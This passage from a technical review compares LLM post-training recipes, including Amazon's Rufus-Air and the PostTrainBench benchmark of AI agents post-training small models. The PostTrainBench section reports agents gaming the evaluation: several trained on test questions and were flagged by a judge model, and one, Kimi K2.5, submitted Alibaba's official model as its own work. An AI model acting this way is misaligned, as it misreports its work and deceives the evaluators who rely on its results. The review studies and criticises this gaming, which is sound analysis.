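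But the search setup also affects the scores. The agent keeps notes in a scratchpad so that a long search doesn't overflow its context window. With the scratchpad turned off, one model scored 10.7 points lower on BrowseComp, a drop more than three times as large as the gain from the whole search stage. All the models had the scratchpad, but some may have used it better than others.

Amazon also used many of the tests it reports to guide Rufus-Air's development. It tuned the reasoning stage against GPQA and kept the coding checkpoint with the highest LiveCodeBench score. The name of one SFT dataset, AReaL-tau2-data, suggests that the model trained on tasks much like those in Tau2-Bench, although a search for copied test questions found none. Such training may help explain the 60-point lead in telecom. FrontierScience comes closest to an unseen test, since it doesn't appear in the results of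 any stage. Rufus-Air leads there by 6.5 and 6.9 points, well below its average lead.

### Newer teachers and a later start

Chang and colleagues emphasise that they used no in-house teacher and left the answers in the public datasets unchanged. But much of that data consists of outputs from strong teacher models, so their model still learned from them. Amazon also used teachers directly in the later stages. Amazon removed reasoning and coding problems that GPT-OSS-120B couldn't solve, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote many of the instruction-following prompts and the programs that check them.

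Zhipu AI didn't have all of these resources. GPT-OSS appeared in August 2025, just after the official model, and the papers behind at least seven of the 17 SFT datasets date from 2026. The official GLM-4.5-Air was 14 months old when Amazon published its comparison, so some of the 16-point lead reflects progress across the field.

INTELLECT-3 gives a rough idea of how much the date may matter. It came out only four months after Zhipu AI released the official GLM-4.5-Air, and it performed about as well in Amazon's tests. INTELLECT-3's main teacher was already available when GLM-4.5-Air came out. But the two open recipes differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the date. To separate it from the effect of the recipe, someone would have to run Amazon's stages on data from mid-2025.

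### Creative writing

Creative writing is the only row in Amazon's table where the official model beats Rufus-Air, by 60.3 to 53.0. Rufus-Air scored 38.6 before the final stage, RLHF, which closed about two thirds of the gap.

The companies' different sources of preference data may explain the remainder. Zhipu AI had people compare answers, whereas Amazon used a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. Human judgement should help most with tasks like story writing, where no program can check whether the result is good. Amazon says it hasn't tried a reward model tuned for style. Rufus-Air leads by 34 points on the hard prompts, which are scored by the same judge, so its weakness doesn't extend to open-ended answers in general.

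### What the recipes cost

Amazon's SFT ran for about 13 days on 64 machines with eight H200 GPUs each, which comes to about 160,000 GPU-hours. That is more than twice what Nous Research reported for Hermes 4 405B, though Nous may have used different GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, SFT alone would cost about $480,000.

A team repeating the recipe could probably use less compute. Scores on the held-out tests stopped rising within the first of the three passes through the data, and Amazon continued from a checkpoint saved at step 3,799 of 7,112. Stopping at that step would take about 445 machine-days, and stopping after one pass would take about 280.

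The other stages ran on 8 to 32 machines, but Amazon doesn't give their total duration. The agent stages also have costs beyond GPUs. Each practice run of the coding agent needs its own isolated virtual machine, and the service that provides the virtual machines costs about $10,000 a month to maintain. A single run of BrowseComp costs a few hundred dollars in search fees.

Prime Intellect had 512 H200 GPUs for two months, or roughly 3,800 machine-days. That figure covers both SFT rounds, reinforcement learning and experiments, so it isn't directly comparable with Amazon's figure for SFT. Scores were still rising when the run ended.

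Chang and colleagues describe their compute needs as small enough for teams outside the leading AI companies. A well-funded company with tens of machines could meet those needs, but the academic groups that Typhoon-S was meant for could not. Such a group could still copy one stage or reuse the public data.

### No safety tests for either open model

Neither outside team reports a safety score. Prime Intellect tested only mathematics, code, science and general knowledge, and none of its six kinds of training task rewarded the model for refusing a harmful request. None of Amazon's 20 tests covers harmful requests or over-refusal.

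Rufus-Air's training may have affected both. Chang and colleagues say that no stage before RLHF explicitly checked the final answer for harmful content, and they wanted RLHF to make answers harmless as well as helpful and concise. The RLHF prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. In the instruction-following stage, they had tried to prevent over-refusal by including fewer conversations in which the model should decline. Without a test, nobody can tell whether the final model refuses too little, too much or about as often as the official one.

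The omission matters because Tülu 3's safety scores fell during stages that didn't reward safe answers, and Rufus-Air went through six such stages in a row after SFT. The weights of INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air are public, so anyone with suitable hardware could run HarmBench and XSTest on both. They could run the same tests on Rufus-Air only if Amazon released the model.

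## AI agents post-training small base models in PostTrainBench

People designed all the recipes described so far. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) assigns this work to AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and search the web on their own. An agent receives a base model and one target test, and has ten hours on a single H100 GPU to produce a post-trained model. The result is compared with the developer's official version of the same base.

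### What the agents may and may not do

The four base models are Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, and Gemma-3-4B from Google. The seven tests are AIME 2025, GSM8K, GPQA, HumanEval, part of BFCL (function calling), the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard, and 245 of the easier medical conversations in HealthBench. Pairing each model with each test gives 28 tasks, and the agent starts each one without any code or training data.

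In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma for HumanEval. It found a public set of coding exercises, wrote a filter for functions that appear in the test, and began SFT on 203,178 examples. Training timed out after almost six hours with 38% done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the resulting model scored 28.7. It then trained again on up to 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3. Google's official version scores 69.5.

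The agents may not train on test questions, change the evaluation script or fine-tune any model except the given base. Another model acts as a judge and reads the code after each run, and any run it flags gets the untrained base model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, mostly for using HumanEval problems. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's official Qwen3-1.7B as its own work, so the evaluation would have compared the official version with itself. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss violations and can flag runs that broke no rules.

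The rules let agents run the target test as often as they like while they work. In the Gemma run, the agent checked its model on 150 of HumanEval's 164 questions before training it again. Each target test is therefore part of the agent's development suite, and the benchmark has no unseen suite like Tülu 3's.

### The first results

Rank and colleagues give more weight to tests on which official post-training gained fewer points:

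weight of a test = 1 / (official score − base score), scaled so that the seven weights add up to 1

With these weights, closing the whole gap between base and official version adds about 6.2 points to the average, whichever test it is. The average can therefore be converted into the share of the total gap that an agent closed:

share closed = (agent's average − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5)

In *PostTrainBench*, the base models average 7.5 before post-training, and their official post-trained versions average 51.1. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the first paper, scoring 23.2 and closing 36% of that gap. The later conference abstract reports 27.9 for the best agent, or 47% of the gap.

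Much of this early progress may come from better formatting. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong form, and the same untrained models average 18.1 when the prompt includes worked examples. Rank and colleagues expect an agent can reach around 30 just by teaching the model to follow instructions and format its answers. Every agent relied mainly on SFT. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always after SFT and mostly in a minority of tasks.

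Agents still beat the official version on a few individual tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma's BFCL score to 89, compared with 67 for Google's version. In other runs, the same agent repeatedly trained on BFCL's test questions, because the public dataset labels them as training data. A flagged run would have received Gemma's base score of 6, so the run that scored 89 presumably was not flagged. Another agent trained Gemma to 33 on GPQA, compared with 31 for Google's version, but that difference could easily be chance.

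### Later agents

Other teams then gave the agents more structure. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) supplies fixed procedures for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and logging. *TrainExplorer* (2026) splits the work among several agents. One chooses possible strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers. The others change one component of the recipe at a time, train the model and compare it with the previous version, as in an ablation. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead builds practice tasks from which the agent's own model can learn post-training.

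The table gives weighted averages. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, here without any added structure, and GLM-5.2 is a Zhipu AI model.

| Post-training by | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Gemma-3-4B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one (base model) | 6.7 | 14.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| AutoTrainess with GPT-5.4 | 25.7 | 32.6 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.9 | 41.2 | 36.5 | 32.4 | 36.2 |
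| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 37.8 | 49.5 | 35.7 | 33.1 | 39.0 |
| The developer (official version) | 49.4 | 63.8 | 44.8 | 46.6 | 51.1 |

TrainExplorer closed 72% of the gap, twice the share that the best agent in the first paper closed. The added structure seems to matter, since GLM-5.2 averaged only 31.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But no agent in the table matches the official version's average on any of the four bases.

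Small differences between agents are less certain. GPT-5.4 alone in Codex averaged 20.2 in Rank and colleagues' tests and 23.2 in Yu and colleagues', while *TrainExplorer* lists it at 19.0. This 4.2-point spread is wider than the 3.7 points that AutoTrainess added. Yu and colleagues tested the agent with and without AutoTrainess on the same type of GPU, an H20, which makes their comparison fairer. However, the agent's average had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs in the original paper, so a gain of 3.7 could be chance if each score comes from one run.

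### Ahead on function calling, behind overall

On SmolLM3, an agent can win one test and still trail on average. The scores below are from *TrainExplorer*, and Yu and colleagues report the same official average for SmolLM3.

| Test | Weight | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Official SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.23 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| GPQA | 0.22 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench, easier part | 0.18 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
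| HumanEval | 0.11 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| GSM8K | 0.09 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 0.09 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| BFCL | 0.07 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| Weighted average | | 36.48 | 44.81 |

The agent's 9.5-point lead on BFCL adds only 0.7 points to its average because BFCL has the smallest weight. Creative writing and AIME together account for about 70% of the net deficit. BFCL's mostly whole-number scores suggest that the test has 100 questions, in which case the lead is about two standard errors. If the test is longer, the lead is more than that.

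A win on BFCL is also less impressive when the official version already scores high. Alibaba's official versions of the two Qwen models score 94 and 95, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scores 94.5 with both Qwen bases. Its higher BFCL score across all four bases therefore comes almost entirely from SmolLM3 and Gemma, whose official versions score lower.

This part of BFCL is also a narrow task. The model is given a request and a function's description, and must write a call to that function with the right values. An agent can spend all ten hours on that one skill. Hugging Face had to train a model that also chats, reasons and writes, and could probably have scored higher on BFCL if it had trained the model only for that.

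The agent's column in the table combines scores from seven separate SmolLM3 models, each trained by Codex for one test, while the official column shows one model taking all seven. The function-calling model might be bad at writing stories, but the benchmark doesn't test it on that. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says on its *PostTrainBench* page that the average reflects broad post-training competence. That is true of the agent, which has to handle many kinds of task, but not of the models it trains. Even if the agent's average reached 44.81, it would not have produced an assistant as good as the official SmolLM3.

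### One model trained for six tests

*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the developer's task. Its system trains one model for six of the seven tests, all but creative writing, in 20 hours on one GPU.

An agent first lists possible datasets, ways to generate more data, mixing ratios and training settings, then proposes several recipes from these options. A statistical model, fitted to the results of earlier trials, estimates how well each recipe would do in mathematics, in coding and tool use, and in science and health. The system trains with the most promising recipe, records the scores and repeats the process.

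The table compares results from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the better of the two agent models the team tried, with those of Alibaba's official versions. The averages are unweighted means, so they can't be compared with the weighted ones above.

| Test | Joint model, 1.7B | Official Qwen3-1.7B | Joint model, 4B | Official Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 3.3 | 53.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.7 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 93.8 |
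| BFCL | 91.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| HumanEval | 58.5 | 68.9 | 79.9 | 77.4 |
| GPQA | 16.1 | 35.5 | 30.8 | 44.6 |
| HealthBench, easier part | 22.7 | 44.9 | 26.9 | 52.7 |
| Plain average | 45.3 | 59.7 | 53.8 | 69.5 |

The official versions score higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is HumanEval at 4B, where they trail by four questions. On AIME, the joint 4B model solved one of 30 problems, while Alibaba's solved 16. The 1.7B model's GPQA score is below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because many of its answers were in the wrong format.

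The HealthBench scores may not be comparable. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, while Rank and colleagues' benchmark used GPT-5-mini. The official scores that Liu and colleagues report match those in *TrainExplorer* to the decimal, so they were probably taken from the earlier results. Without HealthBench, Alibaba's models would still lead by 13 to 14 points.

Liu and colleagues also trained separate models for GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval. Averaged over these three tests, the joint models scored 0.7 to 8.4 points lower than the separate ones, depending on the base model and the agent. Part of the difference may come from the method, since some of the separate models could get a round of reinforcement learning after SFT, while the joint runs never reached that stage. The separate models also had ten hours each, or 30 in total.

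The gap with TrainExplorer is larger. Its six separate models have plain averages of 51.1 at 1.7B and 60.1 at 4B on the same tests, about six points above the joint models. But TrainExplorer used a different agent and three times as many hours in total, so this gap isn't a clean measure of how much joint training lowers scores either.

The joint models are more general than a model trained for one test, but only across six tests identified to the system in advance. The system scored each trial recipe on half the questions in most of the tests and kept the model with the highest average. The final scores cover all the questions, including those used for this choice, so they are probably somewhat too high. None of the six tests measures safety or checks instruction following the way IFEval does.

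### Whether this compares open with proprietary post-training

An agent's recipe is open only in a limited sense. Each run leaves scripts and data that someone could publish, but nobody curates them into a recipe for others to follow. The code that Yu and Liu and their colleagues released is for the systems that make recipes. Rerunning an agent can also produce a very different result. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9 on BFCL, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points between runs. Many of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, are proprietary models that their developers can change or withdraw.

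Alibaba and Google keep their post-training data private, but Hugging Face published the data and training settings for its official SmolLM3 model. For the SmolLM3 base, PostTrainBench therefore compares an agent's recipe with an open recipe designed by people.

This makes SmolLM3 a useful check on why the agents trail. Private data is probably not the main reason, because the agents do only slightly better against SmolLM3's open recipe. The best agent in the table closed 79% of the gap on SmolLM3 and between 68% and 73% on the other three bases. Time and computing power are a more likely explanation. Rank and colleagues note that official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours, while an agent gets ten. With far more compute, NVIDIA's researchers beat Alibaba's official versions of larger Qwen3 models in mathematics and code.

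The low budget also makes the agents' results notable, since ten hours on an H100 costs about $30, plus the cost of running the agent. To test more closely what an agent can add, one could give it Hugging Face's published SmolLM3 data and ask for one model that beats the official version on all seven tests. The benchmark's data rules seem to allow this, as long as the data contains no test questions.
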